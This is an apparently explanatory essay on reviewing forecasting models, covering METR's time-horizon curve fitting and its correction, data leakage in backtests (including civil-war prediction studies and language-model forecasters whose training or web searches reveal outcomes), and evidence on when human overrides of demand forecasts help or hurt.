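METR describes the penalty as a "modelling mistake", and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the repair "a modelling error correction". By METR's account, the program was meant to maximise the likelihood and did something else, so this was a fault. But *C* × *L* − *β*² is a legitimate statistical method, and if METR had specified it in advance, the same line of code would have been a modelling choice that others could criticise.

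Pulling *β* towards zero would have been a poor choice, because it amounts to assuming that long tasks are no harder than short ones. But Barry's note lists several defensible choices that change the results more than the mistake did.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Down by up to 20% |
| Using a different type of curve | Down by up to 35% |
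| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually within 5–10%, but down by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Down by perhaps 30%, but possibly by anything from 0% to 60% |

Some choices have the opposite effect. METR combines several people's times on a task with a geometric mean, and it estimated in an earlier note that an arithmetic mean would raise the average times by about 25%.

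The confidence intervals are wider than most of these effects. They often extend a factor of two in each direction, mainly because a different set of tasks could have given quite different results. In January, before the correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. A 20% cut would bring that to 256, well inside the interval. A 20% cut is also equivalent to only about a month of progress at the rate METR estimated in January for systems since 2024, with time horizons doubling every 89 days.

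The correction is still important. METR calculates the intervals by resampling its tasks and attempts and fitting the curve to each sample. While the penalty was in the program, it affected every fit, so the intervals did not account for it. The penalty also raised the estimates for strong systems and lowered those for weak ones, which exaggerated the difference that a comparison over time depends on.

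Removing the penalty did not fix the shallow curves. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the likelihood falls sharply when a confident prediction turns out wrong. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds log 0.001, or −6.9, to the log-likelihood, compared with −2.3 if the predicted rate was 90%. The program therefore fits a flatter curve. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell by 25%, from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. This is a misspecification, and it had a larger effect than the fault.

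One remedy is to use the same slope for every system. Barry saw no good case for pulling slopes towards zero, as METR's regularization had done, but thought it might make sense to pull them towards their average. He tested this by predicting results on families of tasks that he had left out of the fit. The predictions improved as the pull got stronger, and were best with a single slope for all systems. With a single slope, METR's figures imply a 50% time horizon of about 8.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

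Nguyen and Fithian independently confirmed the result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). On METR's data, a shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. They also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system needs much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR had earlier tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each system.

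METR's separate slopes are a modeling choice, not a bug. Better predictions on held-out tasks would be a good reason to replace them, but the replacement would need the same testing and restraint as any other model change.

It can take work to tell which kind of disagreement one has found. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's results with an independently written model. It found a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's own, but claimed that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too high. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The new model gave 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, and 0.8 minutes for a task chosen at random from those of the same length, which might be unusually hard.

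The author first assumed that METR was calculating the typical figure, but withdrew that claim when METR staff replied that their method was closer to the random one. This made the gap harder to explain. Barry had built a similar model, and his 80% time horizons were about twice METR's, not a tenth of them. He suggested that the other model did not distinguish between tasks that people had completed under timed conditions and tasks for which METR had only an estimated time. Errors in the estimates would then look like real differences in difficulty and pull the 80% figures down. If he is right, much of the gap came from how the two analysts treated uncertain task lengths, which a search for bugs in either program would not have revealed.

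## Finding leaked information behind backtests that look too good

Staff usually look for a bug when a model does badly. They have less reason to look when it does well in a backtest, so errors that make a model look better than it is tend to go unnoticed. Suppose the invented hospital trust tests a new version of its pipeline on last year's data, and the standard deviation of the forecast error falls from 10 to 4. That result is as suspect as a forecast of 300 admissions.

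The reasoning behind Twyman's law applies to backtests too. Suppose one in ten of the invented trust's backtests contains serious leakage, and half of those show the error falling by half or more. Suppose only one in 100 of the other backtests shows such a large fall. In 1,000 backtests, 50 with serious leakage and nine without it would show a fall that large, so about 85% of these results would come from backtests with serious leakage.

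A backtest can also look too good because someone tried many versions of a model and reported the best one, whereas leakage can spoil the test even if only one version was tried.

### How later information gets into a backtest

Leakage often starts during cleaning, when a program processes the whole dataset before anyone splits it into training and test data. Suppose site A has no count for 13 March, and the program fills the gap with the average of the counts for the 12th and 14th, 96 and 130. The backtest then uses that average, 113, to forecast the 14th, even though it was calculated from the 14th's actual count, which the pipeline would not have in live use.

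Splitting the data at random can have a similar effect. Many standard tests shuffle the data and hold out each part in turn. If the invented trust had a flu outbreak in January, a shuffled test might fit the model on data from the 10th and 12th and then test its "forecast" for the 11th.

Revised figures leak information even when every row has the right date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest may include signs of trouble that investors could not see at the time. Revisions can also make the past look easier to forecast. For example, a backtest on Ohio's corrected death counts would leave out the false spike of February 2021 that real forecasters had to deal with.

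Some predictors don't exist until after the outcome. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The invented trust's new version has the same flaw because it uses the number of extra nurses called in on the day of the forecast, which staff enter that evening. The column is complete in last year's data but empty when the pipeline makes a real forecast.

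The choice of test cases can also depend on the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The invented trust would make this mistake if it dropped days with incomplete records and those were its busiest days. Earlier writers did not count biased samples as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do because such samples also inflate a model's score.

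### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in which researchers reported leakage in their own fields. These covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), counted 329 affected papers. Among the reviews in that version that gave the total number of papers examined, the affected share ranged from 11 of 58 in software engineering to all 30 in computer security.

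These figures don't show how common leakage is in science, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported errors. They consider their total a lower bound. Most of the reviewers had read the papers but not the code, where many leaks are.

#### Predicting civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan then looked more closely at civil war prediction, where several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models outperform logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each predictor one fixed weight. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and shared all their code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12. Those four were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models.

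For each of the four, they reran the original analysis, corrected the leak and changed as little else as possible. The most damaging leak was in a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. More than 95% of the values in its test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values at all. The program that filled the gaps used the fitting and test data together, including the column that recorded whether a war had begun, so the filled-in values depended on the outcome being predicted. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, could pick out the narrow ranges where the values for peaceful years fell, which logistic regression cannot do. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Yu Wang (2019) then reused a filled-in dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released.

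Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with simulated data. They created a predictor that could distinguish war from peace at most 69% of the time, deleted some of its values and filled the gaps in the same way. The model appeared more accurate as they deleted more values, when its accuracy should have fallen towards 50%.

The table shows the results as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives 0.5. The "with leak" figures come from Kapoor and Narayanan's reruns and sometimes differ from the published figures.

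| Paper | Complex model, with leak | Complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, with leak | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Yu Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The complex model kept an advantage only in Wang's paper, where it fell from 0.14 to 0.01. That test still shuffled the years, but Kapoor and Narayanan also fitted the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones. The complex models then scored 0.73 to 0.77, and the best logistic regression scored 0.80.

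The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), used predictors that revealed the outcome, such as the estimated length of the war, which is blank unless a war has begun. The best model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.5% after the correction. A baseline that repeats the previous year's outcome also scored 97.5%, because the paper predicted whether a war was under way, and most wars last more than a year.

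These results are good evidence against the claimed advantage, but weaker evidence about how well anyone can predict civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse testing a model on data that are 95% missing, even with the leak removed. The number of wars is also small. Another of the 12 papers tested its model on only 11 outbreaks, and the 95% interval for its AUC of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

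Nobody could have found these leaks by reading the papers. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues missed the leakage in their paper, and one of the critics, Wang, reused the filled-in data. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage when they publish a model, but acknowledge that readers can't verify the answers without the code and data.

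### Backtests of language models

Language models are harder to backtest because they may have read about the outcome during training.

Paleka and colleagues found that the choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a backtest in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died. A forecaster that knows the test date can answer "no" without knowing anything about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another could be answered this way.

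If a forecaster would score 0.25 on such questions without the clue and zero with it, the clue improves its overall Brier score by about 0.01 on the first dataset and 0.025 on the second, which could easily change the order of two similar systems. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

Questions written afterwards from news reports also give clues to their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

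A model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date its training data supposedly end, is also unreliable. A 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. The researchers can't be sure this was leakage, because a November visit was already under discussion in October. They suggest using only events that happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release.

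#### Search engines and date limits

Many forecasting systems also search the web, with a date limit during backtests. Paleka and colleagues collected examples of these limits failing, and *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they fail. The study used 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and retrieved about 100 pages for each, with the search engine set to return only pages from before the question opened. With Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with major later information, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

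The leaks took several forms. A database of missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches. An article from 2016 had a current headline in its list of related stories. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which implied that there had not been one.

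El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to a language model and asked it to forecast 93 of the questions. With about 74 clean pages per question, its mean Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as the 0.244 it scored with no pages. With about five pages that contained major leaks, it scored 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller. They also used the same model to judge which pages leaked, although its judgements agreed reasonably well with those of human readers.

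*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection: a date limit on the search, a language model that checks the pages for later information, date limits on other data tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also distort the results. If an old article pointed to the wrong answer and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the whole article, so the forecaster never receives the misleading version and may look better than it should. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web instead, but they did not test this.

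#### Telling a model to forget

Another approach is to tell the model to use only what it knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models. The models scored better on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of the difference.

Later events might be harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes came after both models' training data ended, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. This is good evidence that DeepSeek had an unfair advantage, but leakage may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek's training data also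 covered the weeks before each outcome, and someone forecasting at the time would have had access to some of that background.

#### Measuring and correcting the leakage

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's scores across dates can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions decided after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, because a model's information about the period just before its cutoff goes out of date. They prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

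They also explain why a vague memory of the outcome can do so much damage. Suppose leakage moves an honest forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. If the honest forecast would have had a Brier score of *b*, the leak improves it by

*b* × *w*(2 − *w*)

For example, a 40% forecast made without leaked information scores 0.36 if the event happens. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 70% and scores 0.09. Moving halfway therefore gives 75% of the possible improvement. Leakage improves the score most on questions where the forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong.

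Zhang and Stadie use outside information to estimate leakage. One method is to check for a sudden drop in performance at a known cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with a second model that could not have seen any of the answers. In an invented example where lower scores are better, the model under test scores 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, while the second model scores 0.17 and 0.20 on the same questions. The first model worsens by 0.08 and the second by 0.03, so the estimated leakage is 0.05 and the first model's corrected pre-cutoff score is 0.17.

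This correction is reliable only if the second model benefits from recent background knowledge as much as the first. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the second model, the leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched comparison had found no significant leakage.

They tested the methods by planting leakage. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy that saw the outcomes had a better Brier score, by about 0.01 when one document per question stated the outcome and by 0.063 when 64 did. The cutoff method detected the leak but estimated it at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. One reason was that most of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the model towards "no" and made its later forecasts worse.

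Zhang and Stadie found one significant sign of leakage in commercial models, a jump of 0.078 at the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That estimate used only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller estimate that was not significant. They found no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious, but their tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, so they may have missed smaller leaks.

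Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leakage in the model's written reasoning. They split the reasoning into claims, check when each became public, and weight each by how much it affects the forecast. For the model Qwen3.5-35B, information from after the cutoff date made up 5.2% of the weighted reasoning without a web search and 13.1% with a date-limited search. Their correction discards the late claims, searches again and bases the final forecast on the claims that pass. This reduced leakage from 13.1% to 1.8%, while accuracy (one minus the Brier score) fell from 85.4% to 83.9%. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains models to use only information from before the cutoff date, and reports leakage of 0.6–3.7%, compared with 2–13% for other methods.

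However, a forecast may rely on later facts even if its explanation contains none. Li and colleagues found that explanations from models trained specifically for reasoning were free of later facts 98.8% of the time, yet these models showed a larger unfair advantage than other models. In Zhang, Chen and Stadie's system, a language model still turns the approved claims into a probability, and it may draw on a memorized outcome when it does.

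### Four tests for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by giving every input value two dates, one for the period it describes and one for when it reached the pipeline. In the invented example, the second date shows that the nurse column is a leak, because staff fill it in after the forecast is due. This test can miss a leak if the recorded dates are wrong, and it can't detect what a language model has memorised.

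The next test is to use saved copies to rebuild the data as they stood on each past date, then rerun the cleaning stage with only the rows available then. If the score gets worse, later revisions to the data or the cleaning had been helping the model. The test works only as far back as the saved copies go. It also doesn't remove the hindsight of designers who chose the predictors after seeing what happened.

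Removing the strongest predictor and refitting the model shows how much depends on it. Without the nurse column, the standard deviation of the invented pipeline's error rises from 4 back to 10. This doesn't prove leakage, since removing a legitimate, useful predictor can also make a model much worse, but it shows which column to investigate. The test can miss a leak that affects many columns. Removing one of the 90 predictors in Muchlinski and colleagues' data would probably have changed little.

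Finally, the reviewer can compare the backtest with live forecasts, which cannot use later information. If the invented pipeline's true standard deviation were 4, the chance of measuring more than 6 over 20 live days would be about one in 1,000, so a result near 10 would rule out 4. A small leak takes much longer to find, since distinguishing a standard deviation of 10 from one of 9 would take about 200 days.

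Live forecasts can also be worse because the world has changed, as hospital admissions did during the pandemic. To check for this, the reviewer can later run the backtest on the same 20 days. If the same version of the model does better in the backtest than it did live, a change in the world can't explain the difference. Either the backtest used something the live pipeline did not have, or the live pipeline had a fault.

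## Overriding a forecast by hand

A pipeline with no faults or leakage can still lack a fact that someone in the organisation knows. In the invented hospital example, a bed manager might hear by phone that a neighbouring emergency department will close tomorrow, before any notice reaches the pipeline. The forecast of 200 admissions would then be about 100 too low, and the manager could correct it by hand in a minute.

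People also override forecasts when they know nothing that the model doesn't. *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?* (Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, 2016) gives four reasons why company planners change statistical forecasts. They may expect a special event such as a promotion or a strike, want the forecast to match a budget or target, want to feel that the forecast is their own, or mistake random variation for a pattern. Only knowledge of a special event adds information that the model lacks.

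People rarely notice that they are explaining noise. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) repeat Nassim Taleb's story about the day in 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. US Treasury bond prices rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both moves to the capture.

### Overrides in four companies

Most of the field evidence comes from demand planning, where software forecasts each product's sales and planners change some of the forecasts, often in a monthly meeting. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts, with the actual sales, from three manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and cleaning products) and a national retailer. On average, overrides improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large overrides tended to improve accuracy,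 while small ones often reduced it. Upward overrides were much less likely to help than downward ones.

Planners spent a lot of time reviewing and changing forecasts. The food company's staff changed 91% of the software's forecasts, and the pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8%, but they handled over 26,000 forecasts a week.

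At the manufacturers, overrides reduced the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the figures behind that average. The table shows the errors, as a percentage of actual sales, on forecasts that planners changed.

| Overrides | Number | Mean error, system | Mean error, final | Median error, system | Median error, final |
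|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' gain of 3.6 points combines a loss of 10.5 points on upward overrides with a gain of 20.3 on downward ones. Fildes and Goodwin write that banning upward overrides would have raised the gain to more than 20 points, but that seems to be the gain on the downward overrides alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers' planners changed, the gain would have been about 9 points.

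The manufacturers' upward overrides raised the mean error but lowered the median. The typical upward override helped a little, but some very bad ones raised the mean. Percentage errors also favour downward overrides. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 100 or 200, and a planner raises the forecast from 100 to 200. The average absolute error stays at 50 units, but the mean percentage error doubles from 25% to 50%, because an excess of 100 is 100% of sales of 100, while a shortfall of 100 is only 50% of sales of 200. Lowering the forecast from 200 to 100 would halve the mean percentage error without requiring any more skill. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) conclude in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that many common error measures are unsuited to judging overrides of demand forecasts.

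Counting how often sales fell short of the final forecast avoids this problem. Sales should fall short about half the time, but at the manufacturers they did so after 66% of upward overrides and 46% of downward ones, so the upward bias is real. Fildes and Goodwin attribute it to optimism, which planners may pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

More than a third of the manufacturers' upward overrides were in the wrong direction, with sales coming in below the system's original forecast. Some of these errors are unavoidable. In the invented hospital example, if a manager correctly adds 4 patients to a forecast of 200, admissions will still be below 200 on 34% of days. But the manufacturers' smaller upward overrides were in the right direction only 55% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 74% for the larger ones.

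#### Forecasts that were really stock levels

The retailer's upward overrides doubled the mean error. The researchers found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting sales, so they might raise a forecast from 500 to 550. Scoring those numbers as sales forecasts was unfair. But the forecasters called them forecasts, so other managers could easily have mistaken them for expected sales. Nobody had worked out what risk of running out of stock was acceptable.

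Experienced people make this mistake even in experiments. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) tested how 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, responded to targets for how reliably stock should meet demand. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when the target was high, although the target doesn't affect what customers want to buy. The remedy is to keep separate numbers for the forecast and the plan. In the invented hospital example, the forecast would stay at 200 and the trust might staff for 213, the level that admissions should stay below on nine days in ten.

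An override can also show that the system has the wrong objective. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 product-store combinations in a supermarket chain where managers consistently changed the software's recommended orders. Managers may do this because they think the system is poor, or because their own incentives differ from its aim of minimising cost. In either case, correcting each order by hand does not fix the cause.

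### Evidence from 147,000 forecasts

Four companies are a small sample, but *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined the public data from six studies, about 147,000 forecasts, and analysed them in the same way. Overrides typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, although results varied between datasets. Downward overrides usually helped, particularly when they were large, and upward overrides were again more likely to do harm.

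They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, although the main argument for allowing overrides is that planners can use such information. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues with little or no predictive value. In a conference abstract, Fildes and Goodwin mention a large error in the previous forecast as one possible prompt.

Still, "just over half" is better than it sounds, because overrides that contained no information would add noise to an unbiased system and make the forecasts worse for nearly every product. So the planners were contributing something, but they may have been correcting for a poor system rather than using knowledge of coming events. In the 2006 figures, repeating the previous week's sales gave a lower error at the retailer than either the system or the planners. A company in that position would gain more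 from a better model than from better overrides.

### Forecast value added

An organisation can check whether its overrides help by calculating forecast value added, the change in accuracy from the system's forecast to the final one. Measured by mean absolute error, this is the system's error minus the final forecast's error, so a positive number means the overrides improved accuracy.

Suppose managers at the invented hospital trust make ten overrides. Three use new information, such as news of a closure, and seven don't.

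| Invented overrides | Number | System's mean error | Final mean error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With new information | 3 | 20 | 8 | +12 |
| Without new information | 7 | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| All | 10 | 12.3 | 10.8 | +1.5 |

If the managers had made only the three informed overrides, the mean error across all ten days would have been 8.7 and the value added 3.6. The other seven overrides cancelled more than half of that benefit. Nobody would know this unless the trust had recorded the reason for each override, because the average alone gives the managers no reason to change what they do.

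This calculation leaves out the overrides that people should have made but did not. In the 2006 data, the 3,174 forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left unchanged had a mean error of 60.5%. Repeating the previous month's sales would have given a mean error of 37.5%. The system had the lower median error, at 13.6% against 22.2%, so it was usually fine but sometimes badly wrong, and planners had a reason to override it in those cases. A review of overrides should therefore include the largest errors among forecasts that nobody changed.

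### Two experiments on profit

The studies of demand planning compare forecasts with sales, but companies care about profit. Two field experiments at spare parts retailers measured profit directly and reached opposite results. Both involved merchants, the employees who manage the product range.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that merchants reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a data-driven tool's decisions. In the later experiment, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, letting merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

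| | 2020 experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The tool's decisions | The forecasts used by the inventory algorithm |
| Effect of overrides on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where overrides helped | Products with growing sales | Mainly high-margin products and those with growing sales |
| Where overrides did harm | Mature and declining products | Some low-margin products |

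A likely explanation is that a merchant who changes a forecast contributes knowledge about demand but still lets the algorithm calculate how much stock to hold, while a merchant who changes the decision replaces that calculation too. However, neither experiment compared the two kinds of override at the same company, so other differences between the retailers could also be responsible. The mix of products probably isn't the reason, because only 521 of the 17,476 products in the later experiment were in their growth stage, and overrides also raised profits on established products with high margins.

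The gains were very uneven across products. In the web appendix to the later experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele rank the products by the total margin each earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the extra profit, and the top three-tenths for 107% of it, because overrides lost money on balance across the rest. Yet merchants overrode 79% of established products with low margins, almost the same share as for those with high margins (82%). Allowing overrides only for the top three-tenths would have kept all the gain and saved most of the work. The benefit would probably be smaller on new data, because this cut-off was chosen after seeing the results.

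The appendix also helps explain how profit can rise when average accuracy does not. Across established products as a whole, overrides left the mean squared error almost unchanged. But the error fell on high-margin products and rose by a similar amount on low-margin ones, where mistakes cost little. Robette (2023) similarly found, in a simulation of restocking decisions with data from a forecasting competition, that better accuracy did not guarantee more value and in the worst case could reduce it.

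For the invented hospital trust, a forecast that is 10 patients too low matters much more when the wards are nearly full. The trust should therefore record both the forecast error and what managers did because of an override.

### How much a reviewer has to know

Kesavan and colleagues derive a condition for an override to reduce the spread of the errors. Let *e* be the system's error (outcome minus forecast) and *d* the amount that the reviewer adds to the forecast. The new error is *e* − *d*, and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is

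Var(*e*) + Var(*d*) − 2 Cov(*e*, *d*)

The covariance, Cov(*e*, *d*), measures how much the overrides move with the errors they are meant to correct. The overrides also add variance of their own, so they reduce the variance of the error only if Cov(*e*, *d*) is more than half of Var(*d*). (The appendix gives errors the opposite sign, which reverses the inequality.) In the experiment, the overrides had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of 2,065, well above the 1,181 needed, and the variance of the error fell by 1,768.

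Equivalently, the correlation between overrides and errors must exceed half the ratio of the overrides' standard deviation to the errors' standard deviation. In the invented hospital example, where the system's errors have a standard deviation of 10, overrides with a standard deviation of 4 need a correlation above 0.2, and those with a standard deviation of 10 need one above 0.5. Someone who makes large overrides therefore needs better information. Large overrides did better in the companies anyway. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners tend to make them only when they have good evidence, because senior managers will notice if a big change goes wrong.

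### Rules for overriding

Organisations can try to allow only informed overrides. The evidence for the usual rules is uneven, and some of them work only if they are worded carefully.

The most common rule is to require a written reason for each override. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* recommends this because having to justify a change discourages unnecessary ones. But in a survey that Fildes and Goodwin describe, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, while none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. The reviewer should state a fact, its source, and why the model doesn't already include it, so "demand looks strong" should not be enough. In the invented set of ten overrides, this requirement would allow the three informed ones and block the other seven.

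A limit on the size of overrides should be a minimum rather than a maximum. Small overrides take time and do little good even when they are right. The invented trust might refuse any change of fewer than 5 patients, which is half a standard deviation. A maximum of, say, 20 patients would block the correction for a closed hospital, which is the most valuable override. However, the 2006 study found that larger overrides tended to be more biased, so a second person should check large ones, particularly those that raise the forecast.

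Overrides also need an expiry date, and reviewers need to avoid counting the same information twice. Suppose the closure in the invented example lasts for weeks and no notice of it reaches the pipeline. The manager adds 100 patients to the forecast on the first day. But the model averages the past seven days, so its forecast gradually includes the extra patients, and keeping the full adjustment would count some of them twice.

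| Day of the invented closure | System's forecast | Correct override | Final forecast if the manager keeps adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | +100 | 300 |
| 2 | 214 | +86 | 314 |
| 4 | 243 | +57 | 343 |
| 8 | 300 | 0 | 400 |

By the eighth day, an override that was exactly right at first makes the forecast 100 too high. If it expired each night, the manager would have to look at the system's new forecast before renewing it. Some indirect evidence also supports expiry dates. When the manufacturers' planners moved a forecast in the wrong direction and then raised the next period's forecast, the new override was wrong 43% of the time. This suggests that many of the mistakes did not come just from expecting a real event too early.

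Double counting can also happen when several people adjust the same forecast. OTexts describes an Australian tourism committee whose technical panel adjusted the model's forecasts before a second group of industry and government experts adjusted them again. The published forecasts for domestic tourism were persistently too optimistic. The chapter doesn't establish why, but the two groups could both have raised the forecasts because of the same good news. The second group needs to see what the first one changed and why.

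Late overrides deserve particular care. In *Judgmental forecast adjustments over different time horizons*, Van den Broeke, De Baets and colleagues (2019) studied more than 307,200 overrides in eight business cases and found that planners made more of them as the date of sale approached. According to a summary of the study by Fahimnia and colleagues, these later changes were also larger and more often upward, but did not consistently improve accuracy.

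Finally, someone has to score the overrides, which is possible only if the software keeps the system's original forecast. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a measure for a single override:

*β* = (final forecast − system forecast) / (outcome − system forecast)

A value of 1 means the override removed the whole error. Any value between 0 and 2 means it reduced the error, and a negative value means it went in the wrong direction. They call a value below −1 or above 3 a "big loss". The measure is easy to interpret but can mislead when the system's forecast was nearly right. In an invented example, a manager raises a forecast from 200 patients to 220, and 201 come. *β* is 20, though the final forecast is off by only 19 patients. Average errors are safer for comparing people or reasons for overriding.

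One result proves little about whether an override was right. Suppose the manager in the invented example raises the forecast from 200 patients to 210, and admissions on such days do average 210. The system's forecast will still be closer to the outcome on 31% of days by chance. If admissions actually average 200, the override is worthless but will still be closer on 31% of days. Over 20 overrides, correct ones would beat the system's forecast about 14 times and worthless ones about six times, which is enough to start telling them apart.

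### Using only part of an override

Software can correct an override instead of simply accepting or refusing it. Fildes and colleagues (2025) found that a debiasing procedure improved the planners' adjusted forecasts. Such a procedure uses past overrides to estimate how far people tend to err in one direction, then removes that bias from new overrides. If managers at the invented trust usually add 20 patients when only 8 extra arrive, the software could keep 40% of each upward override.

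Applying a single correction to every override would be risky. In the invented closure, it would cut a correct addition of 100 to 40. The trust would need separate corrections for different kinds of reason, and enough past cases to estimate each one. Managers who knew about the correction might also start asking for more than they wanted. In the spare-parts experiment, there was little to correct. Based on the figures in the appendix, keeping 87% of each override would have minimised the error variance, but would have reduced it by only about 2% more than the merchants' own overrides did.

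*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) proposes a method based on two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions. Planners were good at choosing the direction of an override and the size of a downward one, but bad at judging the size of an upward one. The method is designed to use their judgment where it is good and avoid relying on it where it is poor. For example, a planner might say only whether a promotion will raise sales, and the system would estimate the increase from earlier promotions. The method was about as accurate as more traditional ones, so its main benefit is saving time. In an online experiment, people spent 38% less time on planning than with ordinary overrides.

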